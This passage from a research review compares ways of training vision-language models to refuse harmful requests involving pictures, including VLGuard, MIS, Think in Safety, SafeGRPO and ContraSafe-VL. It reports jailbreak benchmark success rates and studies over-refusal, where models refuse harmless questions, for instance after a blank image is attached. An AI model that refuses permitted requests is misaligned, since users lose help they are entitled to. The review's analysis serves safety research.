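The retain data may explain this. In Zong and colleagues' text-only run, all the refusals were for requests without pictures, while the 5,000 ordinary examples came from a dataset made up largely of questions about pictures. The model could fit both sets of examples by refusing harmful text when there was no picture and answering whenever there was one. This would be the same kind of shortcut as the opening word, with the presence of a picture as the spurious feature. It would also fit the first row, where the same model refused every request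 without a picture. Hu and colleagues' text-only training set had no pictures, so it would not have taught their model to associate pictures with answering.

A second possibility is that the text-only data did not cover the right harms. AdvBench contains plainly harmful instructions, whereas VLGuard also treats some requests for medical advice and political material as harmful. A model could learn to refuse plainly harmful instructions and still answer these other requests. Giving the text-trained model VLGuard's harmful requests without their pictures would separate the two explanations. The model should refuse them if the pictures caused the failure and answer them if the training data was too narrow.

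Differences in scoring probably widened the gap too. Zong and colleagues' string matching counts a harmless reply as a successful attack if it contains no apology. Llama Guard, which Hu and colleagues used for the leaky benchmarks, counts the same reply as safe.

Results on MM-SafetyBench fall between these extremes. Hu and colleagues consider this benchmark less leaky than the four they checked. On its pictures of written text, their text-only training raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's safety rate from 19.70% to 62.38%, while VLGuard raised it to 95.17%. So text-only training can carry over to words inside a picture, and the near-total failure on FigStep looks more like a product of Zong and colleagues' training mixture than a general limit. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between text-only training and VLGuard to wording, because MM-SafetyBench's questions refer to the image and the text-only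 training questions never do.

### How far text-learned refusal reaches

The training comparisons don't show what happens inside a model when the harmful content is in the image instead of the text. Several 2026 studies examine this in newer models, which have mostly learned to refuse from text.

Such comparisons could be misleading if a request becomes vaguer when part of it moves into an image, because a model would then have less reason to refuse. Zhang and colleagues checked this for the 972 requests in their experiment. Two judge models rated the text and picture versions as having the same intent in 97% and 98% of the harmful cases. The tested models also seemed to interpret the requests correctly. When Qwen2.5-VL did not refuse, 98% of its responses addressed the harmful request at least in part.

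The researchers then measured how far a model's internal state has to move toward refusal before the model refuses. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of the harmful text requests moved the state past that point, compared with 43% of the same requests with pictures. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the figures were 32% and 0%.

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested whether a refusal direction taken from text could make models refuse harmful pictures. They subtracted a model's average internal state on text requests it answered from its average state on text requests it refused. Scaling the result to length one gives the direction $\hat{d}$. While the model described a picture, they changed its internal state $h$ to

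$$\bar{h} = h + \alpha \langle h, \hat{d} \rangle \hat{d}$$

The term in angle brackets measures how far $h$ already points in the direction of refusal, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift. The shift moves a state further towards refusal or answering, whichever it already leans towards.

In most layers, this made the models refuse more unsafe pictures than safe ones, although the direction came from text alone. But at one layer of Gemma 3 4B, it made the model refuse 96.4% of safe pictures. D'Incà and colleagues found that representations of pictures tend to point towards refusal, regardless of what the pictures show. This may be related to the finding, described earlier, that some models refuse more often when a request has any image attached.

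To correct for it, they subtracted the average state produced by images of random colours. They also applied the push only to states that still pointed towards refusal, and chose its layer and strength automatically. Qwen3-VL 8B then refused 78.5% of unsafe pictures, up from 14.2%, and 2.2% of safe ones. In Molmo2, another model, leaving out the colour correction raised refusals of safe pictures from 7.3% to 99.2%. The method also lowered Qwen3.5's score on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with pictures, from 50.8% to 38.2%.

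Like Zhang and colleagues' experiments, these required researchers to intervene, so they don't show whether refusal learned from text responds to pictures unaided. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* searched ten models for neurons that cause refusals. For harmful text, it found between 48 and 130 per model, and setting these to their average activity on harmless requests cut refusals of similar text by 9 to 33 points. For harmful pictures, it found at most nine per model, and altering them had no consistent effect.

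The same study paired harmful pictures with a fixed, neutral question about the activity shown. GLM-4.1V-9B refused 10.4% of the time and InternVL3.5-8B 57.8%. When the picture showed the harmful request as text instead, the rates were 61.7% and 89.2%. The paper concludes that refusal depends on how much harmful text a model can read in the image rather than on harmful visual content.

That conclusion seems too strong for the newest models in the study. Gemma 4 31B refused 89.1% of the ordinary harmful pictures and Qwen3.5-9B refused 93.4%, although the question didn't reveal their content. Unless these models refuse that question for any picture, they must be reacting to what the picture shows. Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning version refused only 50.8%, so even closely related models differ a lot.

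In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in a pilot test that responses were safe 98.3% of the time when the text stated the harm and 53.3% when only the picture revealed it. They then read 200 of Qwen3-VL-8B's failures, half of them from VLSBench. In 37%, the model seemed not to notice the risky object. Better object recognition alone would not fix most of these failures, because in the other 63% the model discussed the object without raising any concern, for instance by correctly identifying a firearm and then giving advice about it.

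They also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each token as it processes the others, in the layers that produce refusals. Harmful words received 16.23% of the attention to text, while the risky parts of pictures received 2.98% of the attention to the image. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a picture has far more tokens than a question. If a model spread its attention evenly, one harmful word in a 15-word question would receive 6.7%, and an object covering 8 of 256 visual tokens would receive 3.1%. The low figure for pictures may therefore partly reflect how small the risky objects are.

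*Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) provides some independent support. It reports that when safe and unsafe pairs share the same question, weak attention to the dangerous part of the picture leaves them hard to tell apart in the model's internal state. Describing the visual context in the query made them easier to separate, but safety instructions alone did not.

Models sometimes comply with harmful requests more often when the harm is in the text than when it is in an image. In *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, requests with the harm in the text succeeded 47.18% of the time on average, nearly 15 percentage points more often than those with the harm in the image. *VisualLeakBench* (2026) tested whether models would reveal personal data, and GPT-5.2 did so in 66.7% of cases with plain text and 38.2% with images, though the text test had only 48 cases. A model that misreads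 an image may fail to give a harmful answer, which would make images look safer than they are.

Xiao and colleagues tried to close the gap with a direction that moves the model towards the state that harmful text produces. After they refined it using 300 samples from VLSBench, Qwen3-VL-8B's unsafe response rate on that benchmark fell from 34.09% to 1.47%. On HoliSafe's pairs of harmless text and harmful pictures, which come from a different source, the attack success rate fell only from 92.48% to 64.47%.

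## Refusing a blank picture: stock refusals and reasoned ones

A model that refuses a request with a harmful picture may be reacting to what the picture shows or only to the presence of a picture. A blank image helps to tell these apart because it contains nothing harmful. Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, gave a blank image to two models fine-tuned on VLGuard. They also rewrote VLGuard's refusals to test whether the stock apology was the problem.

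### A white image raises refusals

MSSBench, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, contains questions that, like the runner's, are safe to answer with one picture and dangerous to answer with another. Ding and colleagues took questions from the safe half and asked each one as text alone, with its own picture, and with a plain white image. The table shows how often the models refused.

| Model after VLGuard training | Text alone (%) | Own picture (%) | White image (%) |
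|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.62 | 32.57 | 42.15 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 37.95 | 42.50 | 48.65 |

Adding a blank white image, which provides no information about what the user wants to do, raised Qwen2-VL's refusals by 24.5 points. The presence of an image was evidently enough to make this model refuse more. Content also mattered, since the model refused less with the proper picture than with the white one. The proper picture's harmless scene may have partly offset the effect of adding an image, or the white image may have been an unfamiliar input.

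The effect was less than half as large in InternVL2.5, which refused 38% of these harmless questions even without a picture. Ding and colleagues conclude that VLGuard makes models overcautious about images in particular. This conclusion fits Qwen2-VL better than InternVL2.5, where most of the over-refusal must have another cause.

Every example in VLGuard has a picture, so the presence of a picture cannot help a model tell VLGuard's refusals from its ordinary answers. It could still become a cue for refusal, because the original model usually answered questions about pictures and was then trained on about 3,000 pairs with pictures, two thirds of which were refusals. Ding and colleagues did not add the 5,000 ordinary examples that Zong and colleagues had used to limit over-refusal. The training included no text-only requests, so it may have affected the model's responses to them less.

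Results on ordinary benchmarks fit this explanation. After VLGuard training, Qwen2-VL lost 7.1 points on a benchmark with one picture per question, 9.4 points on one that mixes single and multiple pictures, and 17.1 points on one with several pictures per question. Most of the failed responses began with "I'm sorry". The other two models had smaller losses, which increased in the same order. However, the benchmarks differ in more than the number of pictures.

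The experiment lacks an important baseline, the models' responses to a white image before VLGuard training. Qwen2-VL originally answered 99.23% of the safe questions correctly with their own pictures, so it hardly ever refused them, but it might still have refused more often with a blank image. The effect of attached images in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, described earlier, occurred even with a blank canvas. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6% of harmful text requests without an image and 88% to 99% with one, even a blank one, while refusal rates in about half of the ten models barely changed. Some of the rise in Ding and colleagues' test may therefore predate VLGuard training.

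The refusal rates may also be overestimates. With the white image, InternVL2.5 refused 48.65% of the questions but gave a correct response to 62.86%. These add up to more than 100%, so some responses must have counted as both. Accuracy alone still shows the effect, since it was 21 points lower with the white image than with text alone for Qwen2-VL, and 8 points lower for InternVL2.5.

### Replacing the apology with reasons

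Ding and colleagues suspected that the uniform refusal labels were the problem. They had a much larger model, InternVL2.5-78B, write new responses to VLGuard's 2,000 harmful requests. Each response briefly explains why the request is unsafe and then gives a safe reply. They left the pictures, the requests and the 1,000 ordinary answers unchanged.

The new labels restored much of the lost ability. On the benchmark with several pictures per question, Qwen2-VL scored 62.90% before training on either kind of refusal, 45.79% with the stock refusals and 61.75% with the reasoned ones. The recovery was weaker on MMMU, the test of university-level questions, where the model scored 51.00% before, 41.56% with the stock refusals and 44.67% with the reasoned ones.

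The effect on safety is harder to interpret. MSSBench counts a response as correct if it helps in a safe situation, or if it warns or refuses in an unsafe one. Suppose a model ignores the situation and warns or refuses at random with probability $p$. Its accuracy is $1-p$ in safe situations and $p$ in unsafe ones, so the two always add up to 100%. The last column of the table shows how far each model's sum exceeds 100%.

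| Model and training | Safe situations, correct (%) | Unsafe situations, correct (%) | Sum minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, original | 99.23 | 4.98 | 4.2 |
| stock refusals | 64.37 | 62.07 | 26.4 |
| reasoned refusals | 91.19 | 22.99 | 14.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, original | 99.67 | 3.00 | 2.7 |
| stock refusals | 63.33 | 60.33 | 23.7 |
| reasoned refusals | 88.33 | 35.44 | 23.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, original | 99.67 | 2.67 | 2.3 |
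| stock refusals | 95.33 | 10.00 | 5.3 |
| reasoned refusals | 97.33 | 11.67 | 9.0 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, original | 96.00 | 19.67 | 15.7 |
| stock refusals | 78.67 | 30.33 | 9.0 |
| reasoned refusals | 97.67 | 28.67 | 26.3 |

Ding and colleagues argue that Qwen2-VL with stock refusals scored 62.07% in unsafe situations because it rejects most images, not because it recognises danger. That would explain why its accuracy is similar in safe and unsafe situations. But a model that refused 62% of requests at random would be right in only 38% of the safe situations, and this one was right in 64%. Its two scores add up to 126, compared with 100 for random refusal, so it did distinguish between the situations to some extent. The model with reasoned refusals totalled 114, which is worse by this measure.

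The sum has its own bias, because a model that is rarely cautious cannot exceed 100 by much. With reasoned refusals, Qwen2-VL was cautious in 23% of unsafe situations and 9% of safe ones, a ratio of 2.6 to 1. With stock refusals, the ratio was only 1.7 to 1. Signal detection theory offers a measure that tries to separate the ability to discriminate from overall caution:

$$d' = z(c_u) - z(c_s)$$

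Here $c_u$ and $c_s$ are the shares of cautious responses in unsafe and safe situations, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. If every wrong response to a safe situation was overcautious, $d'$ is 0.68 with stock refusals and 0.61 with reasoned ones. These values are too close to rank the two models. The new labels seem to have made Qwen2-VL less cautious without much changing how well it distinguishes unsafe situations from safe ones.

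Reasoned labels look better in the other models. In InternVL2.5, $d'$ rises from 0.60 to 0.82, although the sums are nearly equal. The accuracy of MiMo-VL, a reasoning model, rose 19 points in safe situations and fell less than 2 points in unsafe ones. After training on reasoned labels, all four models still missed the danger in most unsafe situations. Better explanations of VLGuard's existing cases do not make up for its lack of cliff-edge cases.

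The scoring may also disadvantage reasoned labels. Among the failures in the safe half, Ding and colleagues found helpful answers that MSSBench marked wrong because they included a warning. In one, a user asks how to improve a tennis grip, and the picture shows a young child with a racket. The model gives useful tips and mentions protective gear, and the judge marks the answer wrong.

Lou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think in Safety*, found the same fault and used three human raters instead. Their figures for the original InternVL2.5-8B on chat questions were 92.00% in safe situations and 11.33% in unsafe ones, each about 8 points from Ding and colleagues' figure. They also sampled the questions differently, so the raters may not explain the whole difference.

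### Two pictures and a reason

Relabelling VLGuard left its simple pictures and requests unchanged, so Ding and colleagues built a new dataset, MIS (Multi-Image Safety). It has about 4,000 training examples and 2,185 test examples, each with a question and two pictures. The danger often comes from combining the pictures. A camera and a bedroom are harmless separately, but a question that connects them can be a request for help with secret surveillance. Language models wrote the questions, an image generator drew the pictures, and human experts and GPT-4o filtered the results.

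InternVL2.5-78B wrote the training responses, which describe both pictures, explain the risk and end with a safe reply. Ding and colleagues added only 500 ordinary examples. These made up 11% of the final training set, compared with a third in their VLGuard runs.

On the test examples whose pictures show nothing harmful, InternVL2.5-8B's attack success rate fell from 84.51% to 0.20% after training, compared with 65.29% for GPT-4o. Nearly all of the trained model's safe responses identified the risk, so they were not just stock refusals. But the same process produced the training and test examples, and the test, like VLSBench, has no harmless pairs, so it can't show whether the model became overcautious.

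Other benchmarks show more clearly what the model learned. The table covers InternVL2.5-8B. SIUO is the benchmark from *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*, and Ability is the average score on five general benchmarks.

| Training | SIUO, safe responses (%) | MSSBench, safe situations (%) | MSSBench, unsafe situations (%) | Ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.85 | 99.67 | 3.00 | 60.47 |
| VLGuard, reasoned refusals | 64.23 | 88.33 | 35.44 | 58.49 |
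| MIS | 71.26 | 87.67 | 40.00 | 61.30 |
| MIS, responses opening with an apology | 68.26 | 43.67 | 72.67 | 59.86 |

MIS improves on relabelled VLGuard by 7 points on SIUO and about 5 points in MSSBench's unsafe situations, but not for every model. MiniCPM-V 2.6 gave safe responses to 49.70% of SIUO after training on relabelled VLGuard and 38.32% after training on MIS.

The small gain in general ability is more consistent, since the average also rose slightly in the three other models that Ding and colleagues trained on MIS. InternVL2.5 averaged 60.53% even without the 500 ordinary examples. So training almost entirely on harmful requests need not damage general ability if the responses describe the pictures and explain the risk.

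Ding and colleagues say that training on MIS involves no trade-off in general capabilities, but it does increase over-refusal. MOSSBench has 300 harmless requests with pictures, chosen because they tend to alarm models. InternVL2.5-8B refused 5.67% of them before training, 20.33% after training on MIS and 87.33% after training on VLGuard. The MIS result is far better than the VLGuard one, but still a substantial problem for users with innocent questions. Without a MOSSBench result for relabelled VLGuard, it is unclear how much of the improvement over VLGuard comes from the reasoned labels and how much from the new pictures and questions.

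Training with pictures made the model safer even though the text of the training examples already revealed the harm. Ding and colleagues used questions with openly dangerous intent for training and kept the neutral ones for the test. When they trained InternVL2.5 on text-only versions of the questions, its attack success rate on the three parts of the MIS test ranged from 34% to 44%, compared with less than 1% for the version trained with pictures. Visual leakage makes a benchmark too easy, but training examples that have it can apparently still teach a model something about pictures if the target responses discuss them.

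### How much harm an apology does

The last row of the table comes closest to a direct test of refusal wording. GPT-4o rewrote the MIS responses to begin with "I'm sorry", while the pictures and questions stayed the same. Accuracy in MSSBench's safe situations fell from 87.67% to 43.67%, and accuracy in unsafe situations rose from 40.00% to 72.67%. The model became more cautious but worse at distinguishing unsafe situations from safe ones, as the sum of the two accuracies dropped from 128 to 116 and $d'$ from 0.91 to 0.44. GPT-4o may have changed more than the opening, but this comparison is still much cleaner than the one between MIS and VLGuard.

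The order in which a model writes may explain this result. An opening apology makes a refusal almost certain before the model has described the pictures. If it describes them first, the rest of its reply can draw on that description. The result also agrees with Kim and Kim's text-only finding that dropping the stock refusal and keeping the explanation reduces over-refusal.

In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how repetitive refusals are in text-only models. They compared about 100,000 responses from each of three safety datasets with 100,000 ordinary responses. On one measure, distinct two-word sequences made up 20.5% of all two-word sequences in the ordinary data, and 4.8%, 10.3% and 15.2% in the safety datasets. The paper presents 4.8% as the average of the three, but that is the figure for the most repetitive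 dataset, and the average is about 10%. Safety responses are still clearly more uniform than ordinary ones.

The link to over-refusal is less secure. Liu and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B on mixtures with different shares of safety data and tested them on XSTest's harmless questions. They report false refusals of 63% with no safety data, 84% when it made up 40% of the mixture and 97% with only safety data. Most of the problem was therefore present without any safety data. The paper also defines its false-refusal figure as a "precision", so it may not be the share of questions refused. The experiment changed the amount of safety data but not how repetitive it was, so it can't separate the effect of uniform wording from that of having more refusals.

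Liu and colleagues also propose a fix that does not change the training data. They add a loss term that affects how a model's internal states vary between requests, and report that the share of XSTest questions handled correctly rose from 51% to 86%. They describe the term as penalizing variation concentrated in a few directions, but the formula as written rewards such concentration, so the reason for the improvement is unclear.

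### Reasoned labels for reasoning models

Reasoning models already write out their working, so they are a natural place to try longer explanations. Lou and colleagues found that training models to reason this way often weakens refusals. On three jailbreak benchmarks, attacks succeeded on average 11.53 percentage points more often against reasoning models than against the models they were built from. Longer thinking sometimes helped on SIUO, where the danger is less obvious. For example, Kimi-VL's safety score rose from 25.00% to 35.93% in its reasoning version.

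Think in Safety therefore introduces a dataset of the same name, whose responses include the reasoning. It has 4,394 examples drawn from VLGuard and SPA-VL, of which 977 are safe. DeepSeek-R1, which accepts only text, wrote the reasoning from a caption of each picture, the question, the original response and a set of safety guidelines. DeepSeek-V3 and human annotators then filtered the reasoning and changed mentions of the "caption" to "image". So a model trained on this dataset learns to discuss pictures from reasoning that was written without access to them, and that reasoning can only be as good as the captions.

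Lou and colleagues fine-tuned two reasoning models on the full dataset and on a version with the thoughts removed. Lower scores are safer on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, while higher scores are safer on SIUO.

| Model and training | FigStep (%) | MM-SafetyBench (%) | SIUO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision, original | 72.20 | 79.57 | 17.31 |
| answers only | 20.80 | 16.37 | 63.47 |
| thoughts and answers | 15.80 | 21.79 | 71.26 |
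| LLaVA-CoT, original | 84.80 | 72.26 | 26.95 |
| answers only | 28.60 | 6.67 | 67.66 |
| thoughts and answers | 12.20 | 8.87 | 74.85 |

Training on answers alone produced most of the improvement. Adding thoughts to the training data raised SIUO scores by another 7 to 8 points but made both models slightly less safe on MM-SafetyBench. Lou and colleagues say longer reasoning sometimes led a model to treat a harmful request as neutral on that benchmark. The thoughts may matter more for the quality of the replies, because models trained on answers alone often gave only a brief apology.

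In the same experiments, MIS lowered R1-Onevision's failure rate on FigStep only from 72.2% to 68.0%, though it had cut InternVL2.5's from 38.8% to 0.6%. Lighter training may partly explain the smaller drop. Lou and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters for one and a half passes through the data, whereas Ding and colleagues updated the whole language model.

Lou and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models for over-refusal only on the safe half of MSSBench, and they averaged that result with the unsafe half. *SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested for it on MOSSBench in the experiment mentioned earlier, where VLGuard raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's refusals from 21.0% to 95.0% and Think in Safety raised them to 64.0%. In the 4B version, refusals rose from 27.00% to 98.33% after VLGuard and to 68.67% after Think in Safety. Explaining a refusal doesn't prevent over-refusal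 by itself. More than three quarters of the Think in Safety examples are harmful, and its published examples show models reasoning at length and then opening the answer with the usual apology.

General ability also declined. The 8B model's average on five benchmarks fell from 77.98% to 52.02% after fine-tuning on Think in Safety and to 16.94% after fine-tuning on VLGuard. On ScienceQA, a multiple-choice test, the VLGuard version scored 5.60%, well below what guessing would achieve. This suggests that the main problem was unusable answers rather than lost scientific knowledge, and Rong and colleagues partly blame responses that didn't follow the required format.

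VLGuard's labels contain no thoughts, so training on them probably also disrupted the way a reasoning model normally responds. For this reason, Ding and colleagues had added thoughts to VLGuard before training MiMo-VL. The model's scores on three general benchmarks still fell by 18 to 21 points with the stock refusals, but by only 3 to 4 points with the reasoned ones.

Rong and colleagues got a much better result by rewarding good decisions instead of supplying responses to copy. They used GPT-5 to label 3,000 requests, mostly from VLGuard and SPA-VL, as safe or unsafe in three respects: the picture, the text and the combination. The model generates several responses to each request, including its own three verdicts, and reinforcement learning favours those with a higher reward:

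$$R = \mathbb{I}_{\text{format}} \times (0.5\,R_{\text{tag}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{behavior}})$$

The first factor is 1 if the response has the required structure and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{tag}}$ rewards correct verdicts but is 0 if the verdict on the combination is wrong. $R_{\text{behavior}}$ is 1 only if that verdict is right and the model acts on it, by refusing an unsafe request or answering a safe one.

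After this training, the 8B model refused 20.0% of MOSSBench, slightly less than before, and its average on the general benchmarks rose to 78.75%. Its safety scores were also better than those of the versions trained on VLGuard and Think in Safety. Reinforcement learning alone can't explain the low over-refusal, since it had increased over-refusal in the text-only experiments with DeShortcut-Align. A more likely reason is that the model loses at least half of the reward when it refuses unnecessarily. The result also shows that VLGuard's pictures and requests don't inevitably make a model refuse harmless questions.

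None of these methods made the model much safer in the everyday conversations of *DailySafe*, where the danger depends on an earlier detail, such as a cutting board that has touched raw chicken. The benchmark gives no credit for a generic warning or an uninformative refusal. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking handled 6.15% of the 195 cases safely before further training, 7.69% after Think in Safety, 5.13% after SafeGRPO, 1.88% after MIS and 1.20% after VLGuard. The differences are only a few cases each, too few to rank the kinds of label. Claude Opus 5.5 handled 92.65% safely, so the cases are not impossibly hard.

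## Same question, different picture

Rewriting VLGuard's refusals left its requests unchanged, so a model could still infer the label from a request's wording. *ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changes the requests instead. Much of its training data consists of contrastive pairs, in which the same question appears with one picture that makes it harmful and another that makes it harmless. MSSBench uses such pairs to test models.

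### Why the wording stops helping

Suppose a user asks, "How much of this can I give my dog?" If the photograph shows dog biscuits, the model should suggest an amount. If it shows dark chocolate, which is poisonous to dogs, the model should warn the user. A model that used only the text would respond the same way both times, so it would be right once and wrong once. The same is true of any rule based on the text, including one based on the opening word, so no such rule can achieve more than 50% accuracy on a set of these pairs.

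The training loss shows the same thing. In the invented VLGuard example, the opening word alone halved the loss on the choice between refusing and answering. On contrastive pairs, a model that ignores the picture can't get the average loss on this choice below about 0.69, however much it learns about the text.

However, pairs make up only 38% of ContraSafe-VL, and the text may well predict the label in the other 62%. If it did so perfectly, a rule that used only the text would still be right on 81% of the dataset.

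### Building the pairs

ContraSafe-VL has 53,101 examples, of which 28,676 are harmful and 24,425 harmless. Of the total, 20,230 examples form 10,115 pairs. The harmful requests fall into 12 categories. Violence and illegal acts account for 59% of these requests, while intellectual property has only 103 examples.

Qwen3-VL-235B, a large vision-language model, wrote the questions. It received five pictures at a time, along with ten examples based on human-written requests, and chose pictures that suited a question. It then judged each question without its picture and discarded any that already revealed a risk. For the harmful cases, it kept only questions that became harmful once the picture was added. It also wrote harmless questions about pictures that could be edited to make the request harmful.

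An image-editing model then made the second picture of each pair, either by removing the danger from a harmful example or by adding danger to a harmless one. If all the edits had removed danger, every edited picture would be harmless, and a model could learn to spot traces of editing instead of danger. Editing in both directions weakens that clue, but removes it only if the two directions are about equally common. If three quarters of the edits removed danger, a model that could detect editing would be right on three quarters of the pairs by labeling every edited picture harmless.

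Qwen3-VL-235B checked whether the edited pictures had obvious flaws and whether they still fitted the question. Three judge models (Qwen3.5-397B, Gemma-4-31B and SingGuard-8B) then labelled each version harmful or harmless. Wu and colleagues kept a pair only if the majority labelled one version harmful and the other harmless.

*SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar et al., 2025) edited pictures only from harmful to harmless, because this gave more realistic results. A harmful picture often has a single harmful feature, such as a weapon, so a small change can make it safe. A model checked the edits and rejected 72% of them, and the researchers then rejected 23% of those that had passed. ContraSafe-VL used a different editor and more judges, so a smaller share of the edits it accepted may be faulty.

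The pictures in ContraSafe-VL seem to determine the label. A judge model rated the safety of the paired questions from 1 to 5, with 4 and 5 counting as safe. The average was 3.84 for the text alone, 4.26 with the harmless picture and 2.51 with the harmful one. In SPA-VL, adding the picture raised the average only from 2.79 to 2.95.

The text-only average of 3.84 also means that the judge rated at least one question in twenty as unsafe without seeing its picture, so the screening missed some visual leakage. This leakage can't help a model tell the two halves of a pair apart, because both have the same text.

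### Comparing pictures instead of answers

Nine vision-language models answered every request in the dataset. Two reward models, trained on Qwen3.5-397B's judgments, scored the answers for harmlessness and helpfulness. The answer with the best combined score became the chosen response, and one of the other eight, picked at random, became the rejected response.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard form of preference training, compares these two responses to the same request:

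$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y^+, m) - r(y^-, m)\,]\big)$$

Here $m$ is the picture, $y^+$ the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one. The formula omits the question because it is always the same. The quantity $r(y, m)$ is the logarithm of the factor by which the probability of response $y$ to picture $m$ has changed since the start of this training. The sigmoid $\sigma$ and the constant $\beta$ have the same roles as in NPO.

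Wu and colleagues add a second loss, CoPO (conditional preference optimisation), which keeps the question and the response fixed and compares two pictures:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y, m) - r(y, m')\,]\big)$$

Here $y$ is the chosen response for picture $m$, and $m'$ is the other picture in the pair. In the dog example, DPO would compare a warning about chocolate with some other reply to the same photograph. The model could reduce the DPO loss by becoming more cautious about all questions on feeding dogs. Alternatively, since the rejected reply is picked at random, the model might learn only to write better answers.

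CoPO compares how likely the warning is with the chocolate picture and with the biscuit picture. If training makes the warning ten times more likely with both, the changes cancel out and the loss stays the same. The loss falls only if the warning becomes more likely with the chocolate relative to the biscuits. CoPO can use the serving suggestion the same way, with the biscuits as the matching picture, so neither picture is always the preferred one.

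The CoPO loss would also fall if the warning merely became less likely with the picture of biscuits. Adding the DPO loss and a small supervised loss on the chosen response also trains the model to make the right answer more likely.

### Results on three models

Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on the chosen responses to 20,000 randomly selected ContraSafe-VL examples. From that starting point, they ran preference training with ContraSafe-VL or one of four other datasets. The table gives the average share of safe responses across eight benchmarks of harmful requests.

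| Training | Qwen2-VL-7B (%) | InternVL3.5-8B (%) | Qwen3-VL-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.49 | 80.84 | 92.03 |
| Supervised stage only | 87.14 | 88.98 | 90.52 |
| then RLHF-V | 87.18 | 89.36 | 90.23 |
| then MM-RLHF | 95.46 | 93.94 | 93.03 |
| then SPA-VL | 93.77 | 94.58 | 95.27 |
| then Safe RLHF-V | 93.71 | 96.14 | 94.77 |
| then ContraSafe-VL | 96.89 | 96.93 | 96.35 |

Supervised fine-tuning helped the two models that started with lower scores but made Qwen3-VL-8B slightly less safe. Its score fell on six of the eight benchmarks, with the largest drop on VLSBench, from 95.27% to 89.78%. Qwen3-VL was already quite safe, and some of the nine models that supplied the responses may have been less safe. Preference training then raised its average to 96.35%, more than 4 points above its average before fine-tuning.

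The supervised stage also affected Qwen2-VL-7B unevenly, raising its average score by almost 16 points but lowering its JailbreakV score from 72.50% to 54.29%. Preference training with ContraSafe-VL brought the JailbreakV score up to 85.00%.

We can't learn much about contrastive pairs from either drop, because the random selection would have split most of them up. A sample of 20,000 from this dataset should contain both halves of only about 1,400 pairs.

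General ability changed little overall. Across three benchmarks, the fully trained models scored between 1.0 point lower and 0.8 points higher than the originals.

The safety scores look very high partly because of how Wu and colleagues measured them. They had SingGuard-8B decide whether each response was harmless, and a reply that overlooks the danger can apparently pass that test. Hu and colleagues instead required a refusal or a warning. On VLSBench, the untrained Qwen2-VL-7B scores 80.05% under Wu and colleagues' test and 13.77% under Hu and colleagues'. A score of 97% on the former therefore means that few replies were harmful, which is a weaker result than noticing the danger in 97% of cases.

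The models achieved these scores without refusing everything. For example, the fully trained Qwen2-VL-7B refused an average of 6.26% of harmless requests from MOSSBench and VLSU. Wu and colleagues report that preference training can increase over-refusal, but that ContraSafe-VL balanced safety and over-refusal better than the other datasets on all three models.

### How much the pairs contribute

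Most of the improvement after the supervised stage did not require contrastive pairs. Training on the best of the other datasets produced 85% of ContraSafe-VL's gain on Qwen2-VL, 90% on InternVL3.5 and 81% on Qwen3-VL, leaving gaps of 1.4, 0.8 and 1.1 points.

Those small gaps slightly understate ContraSafe-VL's advantage, because the best alternative was different for each model and a developer would not know in advance which to choose. Averaged over the three models, ContraSafe-VL scored 96.7% and the best single alternative, Safe RLHF-V, scored 94.9%. Even compared with the best alternative for each model, ContraSafe-VL resulted in between a fifth and a third fewer harmful responses.

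The results on individual benchmarks fit the idea that pairs teach a model to use the picture. On VLSBench, whose questions are meant to look harmless without the picture, ContraSafe-VL beat the next-best dataset by 2.7 to 4.2 points. On JailbreakV, which includes requests with altered text, another dataset did better on two of the three models. But the five datasets also differ in their questions, pictures and responses, so the pairs may not explain the whole difference.

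Wu and colleagues tested the pairs more directly by training a version of Qwen2-VL-7B without any of the pairs or the CoPO loss. The full version balanced safety and over-refusal better, especially at high levels of safety. But the pairs made up 38% of the training data, so some of the benefit could come from having more examples. Keeping every example and dropping only the CoPO loss would show how much the picture comparison adds.

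Two other versions kept the CoPO loss but replaced the non-matching picture with a random crop covering 20% or 50% of the matching one. These versions also did worse, so comparing a picture with just any altered copy is not enough. The crops may have been misleading, though, because a crop of the chocolate photograph can still show chocolate, yet the loss would train the model to make the warning less likely when given that crop.

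A stricter control would keep the same examples and break only the match between them. *Counterfactual Neighborhood Risk Fields* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran this control on a method that uses matched harmful and harmless requests to detect danger while a model is running, without retraining it. The method measures how the model's internal state differs between the two requests in a pair. Replacing each difference with one from another pair lowered a score for ranking harmful requests above harmless ones from 89.24 to 75.32. Matching matters for this method, but the result may not carry over to training, because the requests in each pair differ in what the user asks for and the method uses the pairs only for detection.

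*SafetyPairs* provides some evidence from training, although on a much simpler task. Helbling and colleagues trained small classifiers to label pictures as safe or unsafe, using 2 to 32 examples of each. The classifiers did better on new, ordinary pictures when the training data also included the edited, safe versions of the unsafe pictures.

### A shortcut can move into the picture

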